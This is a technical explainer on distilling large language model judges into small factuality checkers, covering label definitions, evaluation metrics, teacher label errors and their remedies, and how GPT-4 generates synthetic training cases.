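# Distilling large-model verifiers into small factuality checkers

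## What a factuality checker does and why a small one is wanted

A factuality checker is a model that takes a claim and some evidence and returns a label or score for whether the evidence supports the claim. The claim is a single statement, often one sentence or fact from a longer answer. The evidence is a document or a few passages retrieved by a search system. Developers want checkers because large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, write fluent answers that mix true statements with invented ones, and nobody can compare every answer with its sources by hand. An LLM also makes a good checker, but it costs too much to run on every claim. Distillation addresses this by training a much smaller model on a large model's judgements of many claims.

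### The labels

The simplest checker has two labels. *MiniCheck* (2024), which trains a small checker on cases that GPT-4 helped to write, defines it as a function $M(D, c)$ of a document $D$ and a claim $c$ that returns 1 for "supported" and 0 for "unsupported". If there are several documents, the claim counts as supported when at least one of them supports it. The model produces a score, and a threshold (0.5 by default) turns it into a label.

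The three-label form (entail, neutral or contradict) comes from natural language inference, the older language-processing task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) gives its large model explicit definitions of the labels for medical claims. The label is entail if at least one passage explicitly supports the claim, and contradict if at least one passage explicitly states the opposite. It is neutral if the passages do not settle the matter, either because they give too little evidence or because they are about something else.

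Here is one of their example claims, "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections", against three invented passages:

| Evidence | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Our study found aspirin safe for children with viral infections." | entail | supported |
| "Aspirin lowers fever in adults with influenza." | neutral | unsupported |
| "Aspirin is unsafe for children with viral infections, because it can cause Reye's syndrome." | contradict | unsupported |

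The two-label form doesn't distinguish between the last two rows. *MiniCheck* uses it anyway because contradictions are rare in its test data. The distinction matters more in medicine, because a claim without a source calls for another search, while a claim that the sources contradict may have to be removed from the answer. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), a study of medical answers, makes a related criticism of two-label checking, that "False" can stand for several different problems.

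Label names vary between papers. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) uses "supported", "contradicted" and "unaddressed", which amount to the same three labels. Under the definitions above, both entail and contradict apply if one passage supports the claim and another states the opposite. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* adds a fourth label, "Ambiguous", for this case, on the grounds that medical studies and guidelines often disagree.

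### What a label does not establish

In the first row of the table, the checker is right to answer "entail", even though the claim is false and dangerous. In children with viral infections, aspirin raises the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver. The checker judges whether the text supports the claim, not whether the text is correct.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) presents an evaluation framework in which human annotators judge whether identified sources support a model's statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) also explicitly measures support by a chosen source, which is Wikipedia for its biographies of people. To test how much the choice of source matters, Min and colleagues took 30 facts about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, searched the rest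 of the web, and found support for three. A fact can therefore be "unsupported" because the source has a gap, though 30 facts are too few to show how often this happens.

Errors in the evidence can lead a checker to accept false claims. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) points out that even PubMed, the standard database of biomedical papers, contains fraudulent publications. Given one of them as evidence, a perfect checker would answer "entail" to a false claim copied from it.

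Retrieval can also fail even when the right evidence exists. Min and colleagues categorized 30 mistakes made by their best automatic judge, which used ChatGPT. In 70%, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. In another 17%, an irrelevant passage misled the judge, and in only 3% the judge had the right passage but still got the label wrong. A better checker could therefore have fixed perhaps a fifth of the mistakes. A small model that reproduced its teacher's labels perfectly would still be working from the same passages.

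Ji and colleagues report that a text-based checker gave the aspirin claim a 93% probability of being entailed by retrieved passages that did not mention Reye's syndrome. Under their strict definition, the label should be neutral when the passages do not address safety in children, so the error seems to come from both poor retrieval and an over-confident checker. Their remedy is to add a second check against a knowledge graph, a database of known relations between drugs, diseases and side effects.

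A citation does little to show whether a sentence is supported. In Min and colleagues' sample from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones had citations. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), a large evaluation by medical experts, found lower factuality where models cited irrelevant passages.

Some newer systems therefore distinguish whether a source supports a claim from whether the claim is true. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which evaluates the long reports that AI agents write after searching the web, looks for outside evidence because checking a citation shows only whether the source backs the claim. *CompareDR* (2026) has its judge decide separately whether the cited source supports each claim and whether the claim is true, and notes that failing to obtain a source should not be treated as evidence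 against the claim.

### Splitting, judging, distilling

Most answers are too long to check in one piece. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences, let alone its whole answers, mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and score the answer by the share of facts that the source supports:

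$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of supported facts in } y}{\text{number of facts in } y}$$

A checker that doesn't split compound claims needs a rule for judging them. *MedSNIP* (2026) counts a compound medical statement as true only if every material part is true. A wrong drug class therefore makes the whole statement untrue, but acceptable rounding does not.

An LLM usually splits the answer into claims. Ji and colleagues have their LLM write each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ibuprofen / may cause / GI bleeding". What counts as one fact is partly subjective. When human annotators revised the facts that an LLM had extracted for *FActScore*, they split some further in 18% of cases and merged some in 34%. Ji and colleagues also inspected 50 sets of claims from their small extraction models and found redundant splits in 12, merged facts in 8, and in 3 a claim that was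 not in the answer. This last error is the harmful one, because the checker then judges the answer on a claim it doesn't contain.

Designers of a factuality checker also have to choose which statements it skips. VeriScore, a pipeline for checking answers against Google results, extracts only claims about events and states and excludes opinions, advice and instructions. That is sensible for general text, but in a medical answer it would leave an instruction like "take it with food" unchecked.

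Splitting sentences into separate facts may not always be worth the extra checks. It requires two to four checks per sentence instead of one, and *MiniCheck* found that it improved GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points.

Once a text has been split into facts, the checker decides whether each one is supported. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to make that decision. The prompt in *FActScore* is simple, consisting of the retrieved passages, the fact, and the question "True or False?" Including the passages brings the judge's overall estimate much closer to that of human annotators, who found 42.5% of the facts in biographies by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to be supported. ChatGPT's estimate was 82.1% from memory alone and 47.6% with passages from Wikipedia.

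*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) lists the usual objections to LLM judges: they are expensive and slow, their results are hard to reproduce, and they may favour their own output.

Distillation transfers most of the judge's skill to a smaller model. The large model, or teacher, labels many pairs of claim and evidence, and the small model, or student, trains on those labels until it gives similar answers. Ji and colleagues use GPT-4.1 as the teacher and three biomedical models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as students. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole VeriScore pipeline as the teacher, and its student, with eight billion parameters, learns to extract and label all the claims in an answer in one pass. The models called small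 vary in size, and *MiniCheck*'s best has only 770 million parameters.

### Counting the checks

The case for a small checker is mostly arithmetic. The biographies in *FActScore* run to between 110 and 150 words, about one paragraph, and contain 26 to 41 atomic facts. *MiniCheck* counts five documents for each fact:

$$26 \times 5 = 130 \qquad\qquad 41 \times 5 = 205$$

A checker that takes one document at a time needs 130 to 205 checks for one paragraph, because it has to compare each of the 26 to 41 facts with five documents. These documents are passages of up to 256 tokens, or word pieces, from the person's Wikipedia page. Min and colleagues' own judge receives all five passages in a single prompt, so it makes 26 to 41 calls, each of them longer. Either way, the model has to process five passages again for every fact.

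Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriScore makes 60 calls to check an average answer, which has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims. It makes 14 language-model calls to extract the claims, runs 23 Google searches, and makes 23 more language-model calls to verify the claims. In total, 37 of the calls go to a language model, and checking one answer takes about 100 seconds.

A factuality checker rarely has to judge just one answer. Min and colleagues compared 12 language models and a set of human-written texts using 500 biographies from each, or 6,500 in total. Based on the average number of facts in each set, that is nearly 200,000 facts to judge. A developer who wants to use the score as a training signal needs it for every answer the model produces during training. Answers have also grown longer. According to *DeepFact* (2026), a single report from a research agent can contain hundreds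 of verifiable statements. Checking 200 of them against five documents each would take 1,000 checks.

A small checker makes it practical to check each claim many times. Oukelmoun and colleagues split the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces and compare each claim with every piece, which takes up to 31 passes per claim, or up to 713 for 23 claims. This would be impractical with a large judge, but their checker has 435 million parameters and fits on a consumer graphics card beside the model that extracts the claims.

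### Scoring a checker

All the usual scores compare a checker's labels with reference labels, which can come from people or from the teacher. The source of the reference labels determines what a score measures. Agreement with the teacher is called the student's fidelity, and a student with perfect fidelity repeats all of the teacher's mistakes.

Accuracy is the share of claims with the right label. The other scores start from single labels. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, sets out the formulas. For a label $i$, let $\text{correct}_i$ be the number of claims that the checker rightly gives that label, $\text{predicted}_i$ the number it gives that label at all, and $\text{actual}_i$ the number that have it in the reference. Then

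$$P_i = \frac{\text{correct}_i}{\text{predicted}_i}, \qquad R_i = \frac{\text{correct}_i}{\text{actual}_i}, \qquad F1_i = \frac{2P_iR_i}{P_i+R_i} = \frac{2\,\text{correct}_i}{\text{predicted}_i+\text{actual}_i}$$

$P_i$ is precision and $R_i$ is recall. Low precision on contradict means false alarms, and low recall means missed contradictions. F1 is high only if both are high. Three overall scores build on these ideas:

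- Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.
- Balanced accuracy, in the two-label form, is the average of the recall on supported claims and the recall on unsupported claims.
- Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance: $\kappa = (\text{accuracy} - \text{chance})/(1 - \text{chance})$. Here "chance" is the agreement to expect if the two sets of labels were unrelated but each kept its own mix of labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

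To see why accuracy is not enough, take 100 claims, of which 90 are neutral, 6 entail and 4 contradict. A checker that always answers "neutral" is right 90 times, so its accuracy is 90%. For neutral, precision is 0.90 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.947. For the other two labels F1 is 0. (Precision is strictly undefined for a label that the checker never gives. The second form of the F1 formula yields 0 anyway, and scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.f1_score*, a widely used implementation, also returns 0 by default.) Macro-F1 is therefore

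$$\frac{0.947 + 0 + 0}{3} \approx 0.316$$

or about 32%. Now compare a second checker that actually tries. It finds 5 of the 6 entail claims and 3 of the 4 contradict claims and labels the other two neutral. Of the 90 neutral claims it gets 78 right, mistaking 8 for entail and 4 for contradict.

| Score | Always "neutral" | Second checker |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 86.0% |
| Macro-F1 | 31.6% | 66.3% |
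| Balanced accuracy (neutral and contradict merged) | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.48 |

Accuracy ranks the useless checker higher. The other scores rank the checkers correctly, but they can also hide problems. The second checker answers "entail" 13 times and is right 5 times, so its precision is only 38%, even though its balanced accuracy is 87.4%. As Opitz stresses, precision depends on the mix of labels in the data, whereas recall on a label doesn't change just because the label becomes rarer. With the same error rates and equal numbers of all three labels, precision on "entail" would be about 90%. A checker can therefore look trustworthy on a balanced test set and then produce mostly false "entail" verdicts in use.

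Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, show that researchers use the name "macro-F1" for two formulas. One averages the F1 scores, as above. The other computes a single F1 from the averaged precision and averaged recall, which would give the second checker 68.9% instead of 66.3%. The gap can reach 50 points in extreme cases, so macro-F1 scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same formula.

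Kappa is most useful for comparing two judges when neither one's labels can be assumed correct. Ji and colleagues gave the same claims and evidence to two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. On PubMedQA, a set of questions drawn from research abstracts, the models chose the same label 96.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.84. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 76% of the claims by chance. On MedRedQA, a set of health questions that members of the public asked clinicians on Reddit, agreement was 32.1% and kappa was 0.13. A student's training labels on MedRedQA would therefore depend heavily on which model was its teacher.

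## How a large judge produces training labels

In MedRAGChecker, Ji and colleagues had three small biomedical models answer medical questions from retrieved passages. GPT-4.1 then split the answers into claims and labelled every claim. The questions come from four public sets:

| Question set | Questions | Source | Median question length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | Titles of research papers | 15 words |
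| MedQuAD | 1,000 | Health websites of the US National Institutes of Health | 9 words |
| LiveQA | 104 | Questions that the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine | 12 words |
| MedRedQA | 799 | Posts on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs | 167 words |

Each question comes with eight retrieved passages, or ten for MedQuAD. The models that write the answers (Med42-Llama3-8B, Meditron3-8B and Med-Qwen2-7B) later become the students.

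Ji and colleagues put 80% of the labelled data into a training set, 10% into a development set for tuning, and 10% into a test set. The test labels also come from GPT-4.1, so a student's test score measures how closely it agrees with GPT-4.1.

### The teacher's instructions

The prompt tells GPT-4.1 to act as a strict verifier and gives it one claim with the retrieved passages. It uses the strict label definitions given earlier and also instructs GPT-4.1 to choose neutral whenever evidence is missing.

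The prompt also prohibits the use of outside knowledge. GPT-4.1's training data surely covers Reye's syndrome, but the model may mark the aspirin claim as contradicted only if a passage supports that label. This rule also helps the small student model, which can learn to compare a claim with a passage. If the labels depended on medical facts missing from its input, the student would have to memorize those facts or guess.

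GPT-4.1 returns its answer in a fixed format with five fields. Given the aspirin claim and the passage "Aspirin lowers fever in adults with influenza", a good answer would look something like this (the contents are invented):

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Label | Neutral |
| Probabilities, which must sum to 1 | entail 0.05, neutral 0.90, contradict 0.05 |
| Type of neutral | "insufficient" (the other option is "irrelevant") |
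| Rationale | "The passage covers adults only." |
| Quoted spans | None needed here; otherwise a quote of up to 25 words with the passage's ID |

The students seem to have trained on the label alone. Ji and colleagues describe the training target as GPT-4.1's verdicts, and in evaluation they limit a student to four tokens, which is enough for a label but not for a rationale. The probabilities could have served as soft labels. The quotes could have helped catch bad labels, since a few lines of code can check whether a quote occurs in the passage.

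The students may also receive less evidence than the teacher did. Their training setup cuts off each input at 1,024 tokens, but eight PubMedQA passages of median length total about 1,900 words. Unless an earlier step shortens the passages, some students will be trained to answer "entail" for claims whose supporting passage was cut off.

### An earlier version of the method

Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) used a large judge to label news summaries in *TrueTeacher*. They trained five sizes of T5, an older Google language model, to summarize articles. FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, then read each summary with its article and answered a yes-or-no question: "Can the hypothesis be inferred from the premise?" This produced almost 1.4 million labelled examples.

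Using weak writers turned out to be a convenient way to collect unsupported text. FLAN-PaLM rejected 68% of the summaries by the smallest T5, but only 14% of those by the largest. (Other methods have a large model invent the unsupported cases.)

The best student, a T5 with 11 billion parameters, outperformed its teacher, FLAN-PaLM, on human-labelled test sets, with a ROC-AUC of 87.8 against 84.9. ROC-AUC is the probability, in percent, that a checker scores a randomly chosen supported summary higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A student can therefore outperform the model that produced its labels, though this one also trained on inference examples from another source and specialized in a single task.

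### How often the teacher is wrong

Gekhman and colleagues asked experts to check 100 of FLAN-PaLM's labels, and 89 were right. Of the 50 summaries that FLAN-PaLM had labeled consistent with the article, 10 were not, whereas only 1 of the 50 "inconsistent" labels was wrong. A student model's training data therefore includes many inconsistent summaries labeled consistent, but almost no consistent summaries labeled inconsistent.

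Newer judges also make many mistakes. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several on 12 human-labelled sets of claims and documents. GPT-4.1 averaged a macro-F1 of 83.0, ranging from 73.6 on one set of news summaries to 93.2 on a set of reasoning steps, while GPT-4o averaged 76.1. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) used answers based on much longer documents, and a large commercial judge matched the human labels only 74.9% of the time.

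None of these tests covers the medical claims in MedRAGChecker. For those, the best available evidence is how often two possible teachers agree. The comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o by Ji and colleagues covers all four question sets, including the two mentioned earlier:

| Question set | Same label | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance | Reference claims that the passages support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
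| PubMedQA | 96.2% | 0.84 | 76% | 97.2–97.9% |
| MedQuAD | 91.9% | 0.74 | 69% | 61.5–65.7% |
| LiveQA | 68.9% | 0.53 | 34% | 26.4–27.5% |
| MedRedQA | 32.1% | 0.13 | 22% | 14.5–16.2% |

The fourth column follows from the two before it. The last column gives the share of claims from the reference answers, such as those that clinicians wrote on Reddit, that GPT-4.1 judged the retrieved passages to support. The ranges cover the runs with the three answering models. The two teachers agree more when the passages contain the answer. With only four question sets this is a loose pattern, but it makes sense, because a judge has more room for interpretation when the evidence only touches on the claim.

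The 22% for MedRedQA is also informative. If two judges used the three labels in the same proportions, their chance agreement would be at least a third. A lower figure means that they favour different labels, and the contradiction rates in the same paper fit this. Averaged over the answers of the three models, GPT-4.1 labels about 30% of MedRedQA claims entail, 21% neutral and 49% contradict. For GPT-4o the figures are 12%, 83% and 5%. Two judges with these mixes can't agree on more than

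$$12\% + 21\% + 5\% = 38\%$$

of the claims, however similar their reading of each one. They actually agree on 32.1%, which is not far below that ceiling. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from where each model draws the lines between labels, above all between "neutral" and "contradict".

These mixes need some caution because they come from full runs of the pipeline, in which the two teachers may not have judged identical claims. Other tables in the paper also give much lower contradiction rates on MedRedQA. For Med42-Llama3-8B's answers, the rate is 48.0% in the table used here but 6.4% and 2.5% in two others, so it is unclear which mix the students trained on. Still, the mixes above would produce chance agreement of about 23%, almost exactly the value implied by the agreement table.

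### What a student can learn from disputed labels

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave different labels to 67.9% of the MedRedQA claims. At most one of them can be right about each of these, so their error rates add up to at least 67.9%, and at least one model is wrong on 34% or more of all the claims. The agreement figures don't show which model that is. GPT-4o's mix of labels looks more plausible under the prompt's rule that missing evidence means neutral, because the passages support so little of the clinicians' answers. A human check of a few hundred claims would be better evidence than this inference.

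A student can still learn from such labels, but it learns one teacher's labeling patterns. If GPT-4.1 consistently answers "contradict" when a passage is vaguely discouraging, a small model can learn to do the same, possibly with high fidelity. A student of GPT-4.1 would then flag about half of these claims as contradicted, and a student of GPT-4o about one in twenty. A developer who deletes contradicted claims from medical answers would therefore remove far more of them with the first student than with the second.

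Ji and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They interpret absolute scores on MedRedQA with caution and focus on comparisons under the same teacher. Those comparisons are reasonable for ranking answering models, but they don't show whether a particular claim is supported.

### Random errors and systematic errors

How much harm wrong labels do depends on whether they follow a pattern. Take the two-label case and suppose that the teacher flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the claim. If a share $p$ of some kind of claim is really supported, the share that gets the label "supported" is

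$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$$

As long as the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $q$ is above one half exactly when $p$ is. For example, if $p = 0.9$ and 15% of labels are flipped at random, $q$ is 0.78. A student that sees enough such claims still learns to answer "supported", though with less confidence, because the errors average out as the data grows.

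Suppose the teacher labels 80% of the claims that the passages don't address as "contradict". The wrong label is then the most common one for those claims, so the student learns it. Training on another million examples from the same teacher would only increase the student's confidence in that label.

In practice, even random label errors make the student worse, because training sets are finite. Gekhman and colleagues flipped an extra 5.5% of labels at random in a set of 100,000 examples. The ROC-AUC of their 11-billion-parameter student fell from 86.4 to 85.5, and that of a much smaller T5 fell from 81.9 to 79.1. If this holds generally, noise does more harm to smaller models, which are the ones developers want to use.

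Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of error directly. They trained Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on different labels for the same answers and tested it on human-verified ones:

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority vote | 66.3 | 72.7% |
| LLM judge | 64.3 | 70.1% |
| Human, with the deviating labels of individual annotators mixed in | 63.8 | 69.8% |
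| Human, with some labels replaced by minority votes | 63.2 | 68.4% |
| Human, with random flips | 63.1 | 73.2% |

Training on the judge's labels lowered F1 by two points, which is surprisingly little for a judge that was wrong about a quarter of the time. In theory, random flips should do the least damage. They did the least damage to accuracy but not to F1, and Chen and colleagues see no significant difference between random and patterned errors. Their test may not be sensitive enough to find one, since even clean labels got the student to only 72.7% accuracy. They cite an earlier text classification study by Zhu and colleagues, in which models performed well with random noise and badly with patterned noise.

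*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026) suggests, from a related task, that students pick up traits of their particular teacher. Chaganti trained the same tiny model on news summaries and labels from different teachers. Students of a reasoning model wrote better summaries overall, but they tended to invent details when summarising short articles. On those articles, their faithfulness score was 55, against 74 for students of a non-reasoning model the same size as the reasoning teacher. Only 22 test articles were that short, so this is weak evidence at most.

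Systematic errors in an LLM's labels do the most obvious harm when those labels are used for testing. Chen and colleagues found that a prompted judge had an F1 of 92.9 when scored against an LLM's labels but only 69.2 against human labels. The gap was much smaller for their Mistral student, which was trained on clean labels and scored 70.8 against the LLM's labels and 66.3 against human labels, presumably because it shared fewer of the LLM's mistakes. A high score on a teacher-labelled test set is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, especially for a model that learned from that teacher.

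### Letting several teachers vote

One remedy is to ask several teachers and keep the majority label. If three teachers each get 80% of two-label cases right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right in

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 89.6\%$$

of cases. If all three make the same mistakes, it stays at 80%.

Real models fall somewhere in between. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a majority vote across LLMs raised agreement with individual human annotators by an average of 0.07 in Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. The paper warns that closer agreement need not mean more accurate labels, because a vote can override a defensible minority reading. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, found that three-model votes generally improved agreement with the human consensus, particularly when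 the models came from different families. Five-model votes did slightly worse. Both results concern label quality on other tasks, so they only suggest how voting would affect a factuality student.

For the MedRedQA claims, a majority vote would probably resolve little. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o seem to follow different conventions, so adding a third model would mostly determine which convention the labels follow.

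The disagreement itself may be more useful than the vote. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) measures it for each text $u$ with a normalized entropy. If $n$ models label the text and $v_c$ of them choose label $c$, then

$$D(u) = -\frac{1}{\log_2 n}\sum_c \frac{v_c}{n}\log_2\frac{v_c}{n}$$

The value is 0 when all models agree and 1 when they all differ. A two-to-one split among three models gives about 0.58. Averaging these values for each label shows which labels are hard, so experts can focus on revising those definitions. For MedRedQA, this would probably produce a clearer rule for telling "neutral" from "contradict", which corrects the error at its source. However, the method misses mistakes that all the models share, because these score 0 and no expert is sent to review them.

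### Dropping doubtful labels

Another option is to remove labels that are probably wrong. The two best measurements of this for factuality checkers point in opposite directions.

Gekhman and colleagues prompted FLAN-PaLM again to check the summaries it had labeled consistent, which contained nearly all its errors, and dropped every example where it answered that it wasn't sure. This removed 15% of the data and made the remaining labels about 5% more accurate, but the student didn't improve. Its ROC-AUC was 86.0 with filtering and 86.4 without. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the labels were already good enough and that the student tolerates some label noise.

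In *FaithLens*, Si and colleagues started from public training examples that already had labels. For each example, DeepSeek-V3.2, a large reasoning model, wrote a chain of reasoning, an explanation and its own label. They discarded the example if the model's label differed from the existing one. Without this filtering, the average macro-F1 of their eight-billion-parameter checker dropped from 86.4 to 83.5.

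The difference probably arises because FLAN-PaLM was checking its own work, whereas DeepSeek's label had to match one from another source. The *FaithLens* student also learns from the teacher's reasoning, so a wrong label comes with a paragraph of misleading argument. A developer who has only unlabelled claims and one teacher is closer to FLAN-PaLM's situation. DeepSeek's check requires existing labels, which make much of the teacher's labelling unnecessary.

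A simpler filter would use the probabilities that GPT-4.1 already writes and drop, say, every label below 0.8. This works only if the teacher is less confident when it is wrong. *Verify Before You Distill* (AllSpark Team, 2026) found that confidence was a poor guide to which problems a teacher solved reliably. Its ROC-AUC was 0.73 in mathematics and 0.51 in programming, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On programming problems that the teacher usually failed, its most confident answer was wrong 84% of the time. The filter may work better for fact checking, but a developer should test that before relying on it.

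Filtering also changes the mix of examples. Si and colleagues point out that a filter for correct labels can keep too many easy cases, so they add a step that favours varied examples. For a medical checker, the obvious worry is losing examples with the contradict label, which is often rare already. If the teacher is less sure about contradictions, a confidence filter will remove more of them.

### Weighting labels by trust

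Instead of dropping doubtful examples, a developer can let them count for less. Yoo, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification*, compute a trust score $t(x)$ for every training example $x$, as the plain average of three numbers. The first is how similar the teacher's rationales are when it explains the same case several times. The second is how well the rationale matches the definition of the chosen class, and the third is how plausible another LLM finds the rationale and label together. Training then minimizes

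$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[t(x) \ge \tau]\; t(x)\; \ell(x)$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the student's ordinary error on the example. An example with a trust score of 0.5 has half the influence of one with a score of 1, and any example below the threshold $\tau$ drops out altogether.

Yoo and colleagues report relative macro-F1 gains of up to 38.7% on patents, and their trust scores correlate fairly well with expert judgements ($r = 0.685$). It is less clear whether the method would catch the errors that matter most in a checker. For example, a teacher might always mistake silence for contradiction and always give the same reason. Its rationales might then score 0.95 for consistency and 0.80 for matching the definition of "contradict". Even if the second LLM scores the example at only 0.35, the average gives it a weight of 0.70, because the only score from outside the teacher is averaged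 with two high ones.

### Checking a sample by hand

People can find errors that all the models share. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 items and confirmed that the LLM annotators flagged too many items. More votes from the same LLMs might well have repeated this systematic error.

Both the size and the make-up of the sample matter. For *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026), people checked 800 true-or-false labels that GPT-4o-mini had given to model answers and agreed with 96.1% of them, though the task was easier than checking a claim against passages because GPT-4o-mini saw a possible correct answer. The sampling error on the 96.1% figure is only about 1.3 percentage points either way. But if only 4% of claims carry the label "contradict", a random sample of 800 would contain only about 32 of them.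 If 90% of those labels are right, the margin of error is about 10 points. Sampling each label separately ensures that people check enough examples of the rare ones. A sample of 50 summaries per label revealed FLAN-PaLM's lopsided errors.

Human labels aren't perfect either. Chen and colleagues put the accuracy of a single trained annotator on their long documents at about 77%, rising to 89% when two annotators agreed. Gekhman and colleagues got such poor ratings from crowd workers that they switched to researchers experienced in the task. Even established test sets contain mistakes. Si and colleagues used cleaned versions of theirs because earlier work had found 6.6% of the original examples mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous.

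Ji and colleagues chose 86 medical claims whose verdicts had changed when the knowledge graph was added, and had two annotators judge them against the retrieved passages. This sample is useful for testing the graph but doesn't represent ordinary claims, so GPT-4.1's error rate on the labels that trained the student models is still unknown.

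## How a large model builds training cases from scratch

Labelling existing text works only if the text contains enough errors to learn from, and often it doesn't. *HalluPeer* (2026), a study of invented statements in scientific peer reviews, includes a hand-checked set of 1,161 real reviews with only 20 such errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out that natural errors also appear unpredictably, vary from model to model and cost a lot to annotate. Gekhman and colleagues collected more errors by using weak summarizers, but their student learned mostly from the mistakes of weak models.

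Researchers have labelled thousands of real errors by hand, but they keep most of these datasets for testing. *MiniCheck* argues that older entailment data is plentiful but too simple, because one sentence from an LLM can contain four facts, each with its support scattered over several sentences of the document. *MiniCheck* instead uses GPT-4 to write the training cases. The developer then controls what goes into each document, so the way a case is built mostly determines its label.

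### From a claim to a document

The first of *MiniCheck*'s two procedures starts with about 400 human-written claims from Wikipedia. In one of them, more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan are staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts $a_1, \dots, a_l$.
2. For each fact $a_i$, GPT-4 writes two sentences, $s_{i,1}$ and $s_{i,2}$, that support the fact only when combined. In one example from the prompt, the fact is that about 1,000 fans fainted at a concert. One sentence gives the attendance as 20,000, and the other says that about 5% of the audience needed help for fainting.
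3. GPT-4 writes a one-paragraph news article that includes all the sentences but never states the conclusions. This article supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further articles, each time leaving out one sentence. The fact that needed this sentence should now lack support.
5. GPT-3.5 merges the facts into every possible smaller claim, and the procedure pairs each of these with each article.

Judging by the finished articles, the sentences for the stadium claim were roughly these:

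| Fact | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Over 5,000 caravan members are staying at the stadium | The caravan has more than 5,000 members | They have set up camp at the stadium |
| 2. The stadium holds 3,000 | It used to hold 1,500 | A renovation doubled its capacity |

The published example has four articles. With three claims for each, they make twelve training pairs:

| Article | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Both facts |
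|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | supported | supported | supported |
| Without the caravan's size | unsupported | supported | unsupported |
| Without the old capacity | supported | unsupported | unsupported |
| Without the doubling | supported | unsupported | unsupported |

Half of the pairs are supported and half are not. A fifth article, without the sentence about the camp, would bring the total to 15. In general, a claim with $l$ facts yields up to

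$$(2l+1)(2^l-1)$$

pairs, because there are $2l$ sentences to leave out and $2^l-1$ ways to combine the facts. Three facts already give 49 pairs.

During quality control, GPT-4 rejected 53% of the articles with a missing sentence because they still supported the claim, compared with only 6% of the sentence pairs and 5% of the supporting articles. Presumably the remaining text often stated or implied the missing information. For a claim with two facts, rejections at that rate would lower the share of unsupported cases from 8 in 15 to about 44%, close to the 42% in the finished set.

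The checks are deliberately easy. To test a supporting article, GPT-4 only confirms that each planned sentence appears in it. To test an article with a missing sentence, GPT-4 receives the other sentence of the pair and the claim's other facts, and checks whether the fact still follows from them. It never judges the whole claim against the whole article, because the researchers expected that to produce many wrong labels.

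### From a document to a claim

Articles that GPT-4 writes from a list of sentences don't look much like real documents, so the second procedure starts with about 300 real news articles of around 500 words each.

1. The procedure cuts an article into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarizes each chunk in one sentence of up to 15 words. The researchers assume that these summaries are correct, because LLMs rarely make mistakes on such short texts.
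2. GPT-3.5 splits each summary into facts and merges them into smaller claims, as before.
3. The procedure removes one sentence at a time from the chunk. After each removal, GPT-4 decides for every fact whether the remaining text supports it. A claim counts as supported only if all its facts are.
4. GPT-4 also checks the facts against the other two chunks of the same article, which cover the same story and may support the claim in different words.

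One summary, from an article on the Hollywood strikes, says that delays dashed hopes for the 2024 box office and may have cost $500 million. The matching chunk never mentions $500 million. It puts the loss from three big films at perhaps $400 million and the loss from smaller ones at $100 million or more, so the checker has to add the two. The first chunk supports the claim differently, with an estimate of $400 million to $600 million, and the third doesn't support it at all. (The label is debatable even for the matching chunk, because it counts those losses against 2023.)

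The second procedure relies more on GPT-4's judgement than the first, because GPT-4 labels every fact after every removal. It still judges only one fact against a short text at a time. The second procedure also produces a larger share of unsupported cases, at 65%.

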